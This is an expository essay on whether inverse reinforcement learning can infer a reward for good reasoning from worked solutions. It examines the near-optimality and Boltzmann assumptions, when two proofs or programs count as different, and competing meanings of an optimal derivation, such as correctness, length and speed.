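# Many correct derivations and no agreed best one: the near-optimality assumption in learning from reasoning demonstrations

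## How a reward is inferred from worked solutions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number that measures how good an action or outcome is, and a program learns by trial and error to earn more of it. For many tasks, such as driving carefully or writing a clear mathematical argument, nobody knows how to write down such a number. IRL starts with examples of the task done well and searches for a reward that would explain them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to work by Kalman in 1964 and Russell in 1998. It distinguishes IRL from behavioural cloning, in which a program copies the behaviour without estimating its purpose.

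Large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time, learn much of their mathematics and programming from worked solutions. A *derivation* is the full written path from a problem to its answer, whether a proof, a worked solution, or a program together with its reasoning. The *demonstrator* is the person or model whose derivations serve as training examples. If inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could infer a reward for good reasoning from a set of derivations, a model could keep practising on problems that have no written solution. IRL works on series of decisions, so the writing of a derivation must first be described as one.

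### Writing as a sequence of choices

Suppose the problem is to prove that 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + … + 1/(n(n+1)) = n/(n+1). One student uses telescoping, rewriting each term as 1/k − 1/(k+1) so that neighbouring terms cancel and only 1 − 1/(n+1) remains. Another uses induction, checking the case n = 1 and then showing that the formula for n implies the formula for n + 1. Both proofs are correct, and each student could have worded their proof in many ways.

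*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describe writing a worked solution as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Each action appends its token to the state, so the transitions are deterministic. The process stops when the writer produces an end marker or reaches the length limit.

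Because the state contains the whole history, the states form a tree. The problem is the root, every finished text is a leaf, and once two texts differ at a token, they never reach the same state again. Both students above eventually write the expression n/(n+1), but they write it in different states because their earlier text differs. The tree is also too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many correct derivations to list.

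An action can be a token or a whole line of working, whichever is convenient. *CPGD* (2025) describes both a token-level process and a response-level one, in which the entire answer is one action and the episode ends after it. Below, x is a problem and y is a complete derivation.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next step in each state. Multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the whole derivation:

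π(y|x) = π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)

A language model is a policy in this sense, and a human demonstrator is modeled as one too. The reward R(x,y) is a number attached to a derivation. It can build up token by token or arrive all at once, as in *Hista and Numca* (2026), where it is zero at every token until the text ends. The *expected reward* of a policy, J_R(π), is the average of R(x,y) when x comes from the given set of problems and y from the policy. Much of the IRL literature multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1. Most researchers omit the discount for written reasoning because it would make the same correct answer worth less the later it came.

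The simplest reward for reasoning is the *correctness-only reward*, which is 1 for any correct derivation and 0 for any other. Under it, J is the share of derivations that are correct. In practice the check is often cruder. A program may compare only the final answer with a stored one, so a derivation that reaches the right number through a mistake receives the full reward. Setlur and colleagues also study a variant that gives 1 at every token from the moment the solution is reached. A reward that seems to be about correctness can therefore still favor some correct derivations over others, in this case those that reach the solution sooner.

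Most training on worked solutions uses no explicit reward. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer makes the demonstrated text more probable under the model by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over every token the demonstrator wrote. The model learns to imitate both the demonstrator's method, such as telescoping a sum, and the wording.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, a difficulty they call degeneracy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well and the demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal. The problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021)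 stress that more data cannot resolve this, because the reward stays undetermined even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Consider the student who always telescopes. Her proofs are optimal under the correctness-only reward, but also under a reward for correct proofs that telescope, a reward for any text that contains a minus sign, and the zero reward. They remain optimal if any of these rewards is doubled. A thousand more of her proofs would not rule out any of these rewards.

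How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) distinguishes using IRL to imitate a demonstrator from using it to find out what the demonstrator wants. For imitation, a wrong reward is good enough if it leads to the right behaviour, and rewards with the same optimal policies are interchangeable when only an optimal policy is needed. Finding out what makes reasoning good requires a more accurate reward. For example, a reward for correct proofs and a reward for correct proofs that telescope both favour a correct telescoping proof, but only the first favours a correct proof by induction.

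There is a second gap, between what people want and what they do. The same page of mathematics could come from a writer who values correct proofs and is good at producing them, or from one who values mistakes and is reliably bad at making them. The second explanation is implausible, but it is consistent with the page. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not separate the plausible account of a person's motives from one in which the person acts against their own motives. So every IRL method has to assume some link between reward and behaviour, which Skalse calls the behavioural model. A mismatch between this model and how the demonstrator actually chooses is called *misspecification*.

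### The near-optimality assumption

The oldest behavioural model has the demonstrator choosing perfectly. A more forgiving version allows a margin. Write π_D for the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator is *near-optimal* under the reward R, with margin ε, if

J_R(π_D) ≥ max_π J_R(π) − ε

The maximum is over all policies, so it is the best attainable expected reward. In the token tree, the writer controls every token and nothing random intervenes, so a best policy writes a text with the highest reward for each problem. Setting ε = 0 recovers the perfect demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measure suboptimality by the difference between the two sides. They keep every reward for which this difference stays within a declared ε, and these rewards form the feasible reward set.

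The near-optimality assumption turns observed behaviour into evidence against some rewards. Suppose a demonstrator solves 95 of 100 problems correctly, and every problem has a correct solution. Under the correctness-only reward, the demonstrator's J is 0.95 and the best attainable is 1, so the gap is 0.05 and the reward passes with ε = 0.05. Under a perverse reward that gives 1 for an incorrect derivation and 0 for a correct one, the demonstrator's J is 0.05 and the best attainable is still 1, so the gap is 0.95 and the assumption rules the reward out. It thereby excludes the possibility that the demonstrator wanted to make mistakes but usually failed to.

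The near-optimality assumption does not rule out the zero reward or any other constant reward, because a constant reward makes the gap exactly zero, which satisfies the inequality for every ε. The margin is also meaningless unless the reward has a fixed scale. Dividing the perverse reward by 100 shrinks its gap from 0.95 to 0.0095, which is within the margin of 0.05, although the reward still favours the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues deal with this by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) adds a lower limit, so that the demonstrator's gap must lie between L and U. Setting L above zero excludes constant rewards, but the observer must then know that the demonstrator falls short by at least L. Few people who collect worked solutions could confidently name that amount.

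### The Boltzmann model

The inequality limits how far a demonstrator falls short in total, and is silent on which lesser options the demonstrator picks or how often. The most common model that fills this in is *Boltzmann rationality*, named after the physicist's formula for how energy spreads over the states of a gas. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

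P(y|x) = exp(βR(x,y)) / Σ exp(βR(x,y′))

where the sum runs over every option y′ that the demonstrator could have produced. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours higher reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the demonstrator always takes an option with the highest reward.

If option A has reward 1, option B has reward 0, and β = 2, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the demonstrator picks A with probability 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. The probability is 73% with β = 1 and above 99% with β = 5.

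IRL runs the formula backwards. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives exp(β(R(A) − R(B))), and therefore

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A)/P(B))

An observer who sees A chosen 88 times in 100 and takes β to be 2 concludes that A is worth 1 more than B. If the observer takes β to be 1, the same record yields a difference of 2. The choices therefore determine only the product of β and the reward. They also can't determine a constant added to the rewards of both options, because it cancels. Still, observers can infer much more from behaviour with the model than with the inequality. Under the zero reward, the model predicts an even split between A and B, so a record of 88 to 12 is strong evidence against that reward.

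The formula comes partly from the psychology of choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is an instance of Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. It also comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a study that aimed to predict taxi drivers' routes. Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average use of these features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference among routes beyond what the averages require. This distribution has exactly the Boltzmann form, with β absorbed into the reward, so routes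 of equal reward have equal probability. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. This is good evidence that the formula helps predict drivers' routes, but weaker evidence that the weights represent what drivers care about, because a competing model that distributes probability differently reached 77.3%.

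The competing model applies the exponential to one action at a time, scoring each action by the best outcome still reachable after it. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits evenly at the first fork, so it gives 50% to the route that separates there and 25% to each of the other two. Similarly, if two telescoping proofs open with the same sentence and an equally good induction proof opens with another, the action-by-action model assigns the induction proof a higher probability than either telescoping proof only because of where the texts branch. The formula for P(y|x) above avoids this by comparing whole derivations, but near-copies of a derivation then raise the total probability of its kind.

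A token-by-token version can agree with the whole-derivation formula if it judges each token by all of its continuations together and not only by the best. Let r(s,a) be the reward for adding token a in state s, and let s′ be the state that results. Define the value of a state as V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β(r(s,a) + V(s′))), with the sum over possible tokens and V = 0 at the end of a text. The policy

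π(a|s) = exp(β(r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)))

then assigns probabilities that multiply along a branch. Each V(s′) cancels against the next V(s), just as the fractions cancelled in the telescoping proof, and what remains is exp(βR(x,y)) divided by a number that depends only on the problem. Li and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that SFT, without any discount or extra penalty on rewards, is equivalent to one form of IRL with β = 1. Anyone who reads the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model as rewards has therefore adopted the Boltzmann model, whether or not the training code mentions it.

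Here β always multiplies the reward, and a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. Li and colleagues divide by β in their general formula, so their β is the inverse of this one. Skalse multiplies by β but calls it a temperature, a word that elsewhere usually refers to the inverse.

In the numerical example, one option was better by assumption, and the only uncertainty was how consistently the demonstrator would choose it. The sum of fractions has thousands of correct proofs, and the correctness-only reward is 1 for each of them. What does it mean to call a demonstrator near-optimal when they have written down one of many correct solutions?

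## When two derivations count as different

Counting the correct solutions to a problem requires deciding whether two texts are different solutions or the same solution written in two ways. The theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is a good test case because several of its proofs fit into a few lines. For n = 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

### Three proofs of one theorem

The k-th odd number is 2k − 1, so the claim is that

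1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The proof by induction begins with n = 1, where both sides equal 1. If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)², which is the formula for k + 1. The formula therefore holds for every n.

The telescoping proof starts from the fact that every odd number is the difference between two neighbouring squares: 2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)². The sum becomes

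(1² − 0²) + (2² − 1²) + … + (n² − (n − 1)²)

Each square between 0² and n² appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave n² − 0² = n².

The pairing proof matches the first term with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Call the sum S and write it twice, the second time backwards:

S = 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1)

S = (2n − 1) + … + 3 + 1

Each column adds up to 2n and there are n columns, so 2S = 2n² and S = n². In *Sums of Integers*, Dawson (2015) connects this proof with the story of the schoolboy Gauss adding up the first hundred integers. Dawson compares the proof with the proof by induction and two proofs by picture, and asks which of the four are essentially different, and on what grounds.

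### Wording, arrangement and method

The smallest differences between correct proofs are in wording. One student writes "suppose the formula holds for k", another writes "assume the claim for m", and the rest of their proofs agree line by line. Larger differences are in arrangement, meaning the order and size of the steps. A proof by induction can prove the case n = 1 first or last, and it can expand (k + 1)² on a separate line or leave that to the reader. The largest differences are in *method*, the main idea of a derivation, which many texts can share. *Stylistic variation* is any difference between derivations that leaves both correct. It includes wording, order, step size, and a writer's habit of using one method where another would have worked.

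Step size is a matter of style until a skipped step leaves the proof incomplete. *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd integers are squares* (2023), by Sangwin and Tanswell, includes a proof by Sangwin that splits the odd numbers into 1 + 5 + 9 + … and 3 + 7 + 11 + … and rearranges each part. A reader pointed out that the proof as written works only when n is even. Swapping a few terms fixes this, and an expert might have just written "similarly when n is odd". Whether the original counts as incomplete or as skipping a routine step depends on how strict the examiner is.

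Differences at the three levels multiply. Suppose a proof uses six lemmas (smaller results that the writer proves along the way), and none depends on another. The writer can put them in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. If each lemma has two equally good wordings, every order comes in 2⁶ = 64 versions, which makes 46,080 texts. If each lemma also has one routine line that the writer may include or skip, the total is 2,949,120. With a choice of three methods for each lemma, it passes two billion. Dependence between lemmas reduces these numbers only slowly. If one particular lemma has to come before another, 360 of the 720 orders remain.

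In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) write that a mathematical question can have "millions" of equally valid solutions, differing in everything from approach to spacing and punctuation. They give the figure as an illustration, not a measurement, but six lemmas with two binary choices each are enough to reach it.

### Whether induction and telescoping are one method

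It is easy to see when two derivations differ in wording or arrangement, but harder to say when they use different methods. Sangwin and Tanswell look for the "essence" of a proof, the fundamental idea that establishes the theorem, and they separate it from the type of argument, such as induction or contradiction. By this standard, induction and telescoping belong together, because both rely on the fact that neighbouring squares differ by an odd number. Pairing has a different essence, which is that adding a list of evenly spaced numbers to its reversal gives columns with equal sums. Sangwin and Tanswell find a third essence in proofs that build on sums the reader already knows, such as 2(1 + 2 + … + n) − n = n(n + 1) − n = n².

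A few small edits turn the induction proof into the telescoping one. The inductive step is k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)². Moving k² to the other side gives 2k + 1 = (k + 1)² − k², and adding up these equations for every k from 0 to n − 1 gives the telescoping proof. Conversely, a fully rigorous proof of the general theorem behind telescoping needs induction. Even so, a teacher who wants to know whether a student has learned induction would not accept the telescoping proof as evidence, so the teacher's division is finer than the one by essence.

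Sangwin and Tanswell also informally tested the idea of an essence. They took a picture proof in which the odd numbers form zigzags that fit together into a square, and each independently translated it into algebra. Tanswell applied the known formula for 1 + 2 + … + m to two subsequences of the odd numbers. Sangwin rearranged the terms into two lists and reversed one of them. The results looked substantially different, although both were meant to preserve the picture's idea. Two people and one picture are little evidence, but the result counts against the idea that an essence survives translation unchanged. Sangwin and Tanswell conclude that the form of presentation affects the ideas.

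*Only one proof*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, suggests more generally that the differences between two arguments seem to matter less the more powerful the reader's intellect. Its example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel, Haken and Koch proved it first, and Robertson and colleagues later gave another proof. Each team found a set of local patterns such that every map must contain at least one, but no smallest counterexample can contain any. The message answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether the two proofs are essentially the same.

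### Formal tests for the identity of proofs

David Hilbert considered including the question of when two derivations count as different in his 1900 list of problems but left it out, as Doubrovinski (2025) recalls in *A metric on programs computing the same function*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers returned to it in a 2007 blog post, asking when two proofs are essentially the same. The most exact answers come from proof theory, the branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects. Its proofs are formal derivations, in which every step applies a stated rule. Došen, in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, surveys two criteria that date from around 1970.

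Dag Prawitz proposed to ignore detours when comparing derivations. A derivation makes a detour when it introduces a logical connective and then immediately eliminates it. For example, it may prove A, prove B, combine them into "A and B", and then conclude A from the combination. Deleting the work on B leaves a shorter derivation of A. A derivation with no detours is in *normal form*, and removing detours is called *normalisation*. For Prawitz, two derivations represent the same proof exactly when one can be turned into the other by a series of steps that each remove or add a detour. Došen compares this claim to Church's thesis, the claim that a certain formal definition captures what "computable" means. Both try to make an informal notion exact, so nobody should expect a formal proof of either.

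Normalisation handles the 720 orders of six independent lemmas well, because it counts them all as one proof. Formally, a lemma is a detour in which the writer proves the lemma, derives the main result assuming it holds, and then combines the two. Normalisation removes the detour by copying the lemma's proof into each place where the main argument uses it, which erases the lemmas' original order.

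The logician Solomon Feferman thought that normalisation sometimes discards too much. Suppose a student proves the odd-number theorem for every n and concludes that the first ten odd numbers add up to 100. Normalisation removes the general statement as a detour and leaves a proof about ten alone, so Prawitz's criterion counts the two proofs as the same. Feferman objected to equating such proofs because the one that goes through the general statement contains more information. Prawitz replied that he took a proof to be the result of applying certain operations, not a collection of sentences. Feferman's distinction matters for a student who wants to learn from the text, because only the longer proof also covers the sum of eleven odd numbers.

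Joachim Lambek suggested the second criterion, *generality*, which counts two derivations as different if they generalise differently. To generalise a derivation, one replaces its letters with different letters as far as the rules allow. For example, one can conclude p from "p and p" by taking either the left half or the right half. Taking the left half generalises to "from p and q, conclude p", and taking the right half generalises to "from p and q, conclude q", so the two derivations count as different proofs.

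The two criteria agree only in limited parts of logic, for example when "and" is the only connective, and they disagree once implication is added. Došen also observes that nobody had yet studied generality outside propositional logic, which cannot express a statement about all n. The generality criterion therefore does not settle whether the odd-number proofs differ. Prawitz's criterion extends to statements about all n, and it would very likely keep the three proofs apart, because deleting detours does not turn an argument about neighbouring squares into one about reversed lists. It would also keep apart many proofs that mathematicians regard as the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, make this complaint about the existing criteria in general. Under these criteria, proofs count as the same if they differ only in variable names or detours,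 whereas mathematicians also disregard much larger rearrangements.

A more generous criterion that groups proofs by method would not solve this problem in the simplest logics. Došen reports that where the two criteria agree, they are *maximal*, meaning that adding any further general rule of identification makes all derivations with the same premises and conclusion equal.

Some formal systems deliberately accept that outcome. In type theory, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the objects of that type. Under *proof irrelevance*, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, follows this rule, so it treats the three proofs of the odd-number theorem as interchangeable, and no later result can depend on which of them a library contains. This suits a library of theorems, where only the truth of each result matters. The correctness-only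 reward also ignores the differences. Došen holds that assuming a conclusion never has more than one proof from given premises would make the study of proof identity trivial.

### Programs that do the same job

The Curry–Howard correspondence exactly matches formal proofs in certain systems to programs in certain languages. One might therefore hope to determine when two programs count as different and apply the answer to proofs.

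Proofs of the odd-number theorem can be matched with programs. The course notes *What Every CMPT 225 Student Should Know About Mathematical Induction* turn the induction into a program that calls itself. To add up the first n odd numbers, it finds the sum of the first n − 1 and adds 2n − 1. A second program could multiply n by n, and a third could write the list forwards and backwards, add the columns and halve the result. All three return the same output for every positive n, which makes them *input-output equivalent*. Knowing that the first two always agree amounts to knowing the odd-number theorem. The programs do very different amounts of work, though. For n = 1,000, the first calls itself 999 times, while the second does one multiplication.

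No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. This follows from Rice's theorem. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, such as returning n² for every n, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. Some pairs are still easy to decide, such as the pair settled by induction above. In practice, programmers usually run a program on a finite set of test inputs, but a program that returns n² up to n = 1,000 and 0 afterwards passes every test on inputs up to 1,000.

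Even a perfect test of input-output equivalence would ignore method. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, points out that quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms for sorting a list. Comparing program texts is too strict, because adding a comment would make a new algorithm. Blass and colleagues argue that no relation between these extremes can group programs by algorithm.

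Their first argument is that competent people disagree about whether two procedures are the same. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of 21 and 6 subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 21 and 6 become 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3. The modern version uses division instead. Dividing 21 by 6 leaves a remainder of 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is again 3. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although the first can take several subtractions to do what the second does in one division, and a child who cannot yet divide can carry out only the first.

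Whether two derivations count as different may depend on the purpose, even for one person. Suppose one program computes g, another computes f, and we want f(g(x)). One solution computes g(x), stores it and passes it to f, which is fast but needs memory for the whole intermediate result. Another recomputes each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone programming a device with very little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare might call the choice an implementation detail.

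The third argument would apply even if one person judged every case for one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting the papers one at a time, and merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm, if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger never seems to change the algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Grouping things into classes requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, and the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm" does not meet this requirement. Blass and colleagues find a similar grey area for proofs, and the edits that turned induction into telescoping are a short example of such a chain of small changes.

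Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the function computed by any program it is applied to. A rule's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that carries it out, and a chain is as complex as its most complex rule. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the least complex chain connecting them. A rule that adds a comment is simple, so programs that differ only in their comments are close together.

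The safety requirement rules out converting one program into another by copying the second into the first as a comment, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch that runs the comment instead of the original. Flipping the switch is simple, but it is not safe for every program, because a comment may contain code that computes something else and no rule can check this in general. Doubrovinski proves that for any distance, there are two programs that compute the same function and are at least that far apart.

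This distance has a weakness as a test of method, because repeating a small change a million times adds no more to it than making the change once. "Increase the stack size by one" is a single simple rule, so mergesort lies close to a version that keeps a million exam papers in one stack and sorts them by insertion. The distance also can't be calculated in general. Doubrovinski proves that, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor, even with an imaginary device that identifies which programs will halt.

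### How many proofs a theorem has

People have nevertheless counted proofs. The largest well-known collection is for Pythagoras's theorem, that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle together equal the square on the longest side. *The Pythagorean Proposition* (Loomis, 1968, a reissue of a 1940 book) presents 370 proofs: 109 algebraic, 255 geometric, 4 that use quaternions (a kind of four-part number) and 2 that use mass and velocity. A web page, *Pythagoras' Theorem*, credits the same book with 365 "more or less distinct" proofs.

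The total depends heavily on what Loomis counted as a separate proof. He classified the geometric proofs by the type of figure, although one figure can serve several arguments and vice versa. In his table of contents, he mentioned several thousand possible proofs from similar triangles alone, and he called the number of algebraic and geometric proofs limitless. At least one entry, his sixteenth algebraic proof, is invalid because it assumes the theorem, derives something true from it, and concludes that the theorem must be true. Loomis also declared trigonometric proofs impossible. *A New Approach to Proving the Pythagorean Theorem* (Shene, 2025) calls that claim false and describes the trigonometric proof that Ne'Kiya Jackson and Calcea Johnson presented in 2023.

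Counts of proofs that √2 is irrational vary by an even larger factor. *Descending proofs into algorithms* (2016) reports that the educational website Cut the Knot lists 28. All seem to rely either on infinite descent, in which any solution would lead to a smaller one without end, or on some other contradiction. The mathematicians John Conway and Joseph Shipman distinguished seven proofs in their paper "Extreme Proofs". Shipman (2020) mentions that paper in *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, a message to the same mailing list. Sangwin (2023), in *Sums of the first n odd integers*, cites a book by Philip Ording that compares 99 "proofs" of a single theorem to discuss mathematical style.

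The odd-number proofs count as three if one compares texts or treats induction and telescoping as different, as two if one compares essences, and as one under proof irrelevance. These counts use different criteria, and no mathematical fact makes one of them the true number of solutions. A problem has many correct derivations if one counts differences in wording or arrangement, and usually several if one counts only differences in method. The Boltzmann formula assigns probabilities to "options", so anyone who applies it to derivations has to decide what counts as one option.

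## What "optimal" could mean for a derivation

Once we decide what counts as one option, we can list the correct derivations, but near-optimality also requires ranking them. People praise a solution for being right, short, quick to find, easy to check, clear, or good to learn from. Any of these qualities could serve as the reward in the near-optimality inequality, and the ranking of the proofs of the odd-number theorem depends on which one we choose.

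### Correctness

Under the weakest criterion, a derivation is optimal if every step is valid. The three proofs of the odd-number theorem are then all optimal, and so is every valid rewording of them. A demonstrator who writes only valid proofs is exactly optimal, whatever methods and style they tend to use.

The best argument for this criterion is that mathematicians mostly agree on which proofs meet it. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a picture-based argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

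Mathematicians can also disagree about elementary proofs. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research mathematicians a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and found that they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. All of them could easily follow the mathematics, so they may have disagreed about how much a proof is allowed to leave out. Sangwin's proof that worked only for even n raised the same difficulty. Correctness is therefore a clear criterion for most derivations, but not for those that skip steps.

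### Shortness

A derivation is optimal by length if no other correct derivation is shorter. Length is an attractive criterion because anyone can count it and most readers recognise padding as a fault. But length can mean the number of symbols or the number of steps, which Buss (2021) distinguishes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. A writer can reduce the steps by making each line longer, so the proof with the fewest steps may not have the fewest symbols.

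The count also requires a proof system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. *Proof Complexity Notes* credits the computer scientists Cook and Reckhow with noticing that the length of the shortest proof depends on both the statement and the proof system.

Changing the system can change the answer enormously. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that some theorems with long proofs in one system of arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a stronger one. He gave no proof of this *speed-up theorem*, and Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits later proofs to Parikh, Krajíček and Buss. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, measured length in steps and showed that if the stronger system proves a statement in k steps, no computable function of k limits how many steps the weaker system may need.

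A sentence about its own proofs shows how such a gap can arise. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols". If the sentence were false, such a proof would exist, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the sentence is true and has no proof with fewer than a googolplex symbols. It does have a longer proof, which checks every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and finds that none proves the sentence. The argument above is short, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. A stronger system that adds a suitable assumption of this kind has a short proof.

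Two systems can differ in this way even if they prove the same statements. Pakhomov compared two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not general multiplication. One set includes induction. The other has an axiom for each number k, which states that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, … or k − 1 when divided by k. With induction, there is a short proof that every number can be divided with remainder by every y below 2^(2^n). Without induction, any proof of this has to use a remainder axiom whose number of cases is doubly exponential in n. For n = 6, that is more than four billion cases.

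Even with these theorems, every provable statement has a shortest proof (or several of equal length) once the system and the unit are fixed, because lengths are whole numbers and cannot decrease for ever. The theorems guarantee that some statements have dramatically shorter proofs in a stronger system, but the known examples are specially built, and the theorems do not imply the same for an ordinary exercise. The choice of system matters less for the odd-number theorem. Its telescoping proof is very short if the reader accepts the cancellation of neighbouring terms as a single step, but justifying that cancellation from the axioms takes an induction of its own.

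Even after the system is fixed, the length of the shortest proof can be hard to determine. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist. In *Minimum Propositional Proof Length Is NP-Hard to Linearly Approximate*, Alekhnovich, Buss and colleagues proved that even estimating the minimum length is NP-hard for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In an extended abstract of the work, they showed that no efficient method can always estimate this length to within a constant factor, even a factor of a million, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved efficiently.

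The journal version strengthens this to a factor of 2^(log^(1−o(1)) n). The o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent is only slightly smaller than log n. The factor eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n. The result covers almost all natural proof systems for propositional logic and usually applies whether one measures proof length in symbols or inferences.

This is a worst-case result. No efficient method succeeds on all formulas, but some formulas, perhaps most of those that people care about, may still have shortest proofs that are easy to find. The result also does not apply directly to proofs in ordinary English. It does undermine a general assumption that a demonstrator's proof is within, say, 10% of the shortest, because for hard enough problems neither the demonstrator nor an observer has an efficient way to tell.

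### Fast programs and Blum's theorem

For programs, speed is usually a more useful measure than length of text, and "optimal" has an established meaning for it. A program that sorts a list of n items by comparing them needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to n log n. Mergesort stays within a constant factor of this limit, so it is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that no other comparison sort is faster by more than a constant factor on long lists.

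Theorists ignore constant factors because these depend on the machine. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on tapes. By packing several symbols into one, a designer can divide the number of steps by any chosen constant, apart from a small overhead for reading the input. The algorithm is essentially the same, but each step does more work, much as a proof has fewer lines when each line covers more reasoning.

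Some functions have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his *speedup theorem*, which holds for any size of improvement we choose in advance. For example, there is a computable function such that for every program computing it, another program takes at most t steps where the first takes 2^t, on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be sped up in the same way, so no program is the fastest.

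A function with so large a speedup must be extraordinarily slow to compute with any program, because an ordinary running time would allow only a few such improvements. Blum constructed his functions to have this property. The theorem does not show that familiar tasks such as sorting or squaring a number lack a best program, and mergesort is a best program for sorting, up to a constant. But because some computable functions have no fastest program, anyone who assumes that reasoning demonstrations come from a near-optimal programmer has to establish that the task in question has an optimum.

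### The cost of finding a derivation

Someone with a deadline may care less about the finished text than about how long it takes to produce. By this criterion, the best derivation is the one that takes the least time to find, including failed attempts. If each attempt with some method takes c minutes and succeeds independently with probability p, the expected time to the first success is c/p. An elegant idea that takes 4 minutes to try and works one time in five takes 20 minutes on average. A routine calculation that takes 12 minutes and works three times in four takes 16, so it is the better choice, although it produces the longer text.

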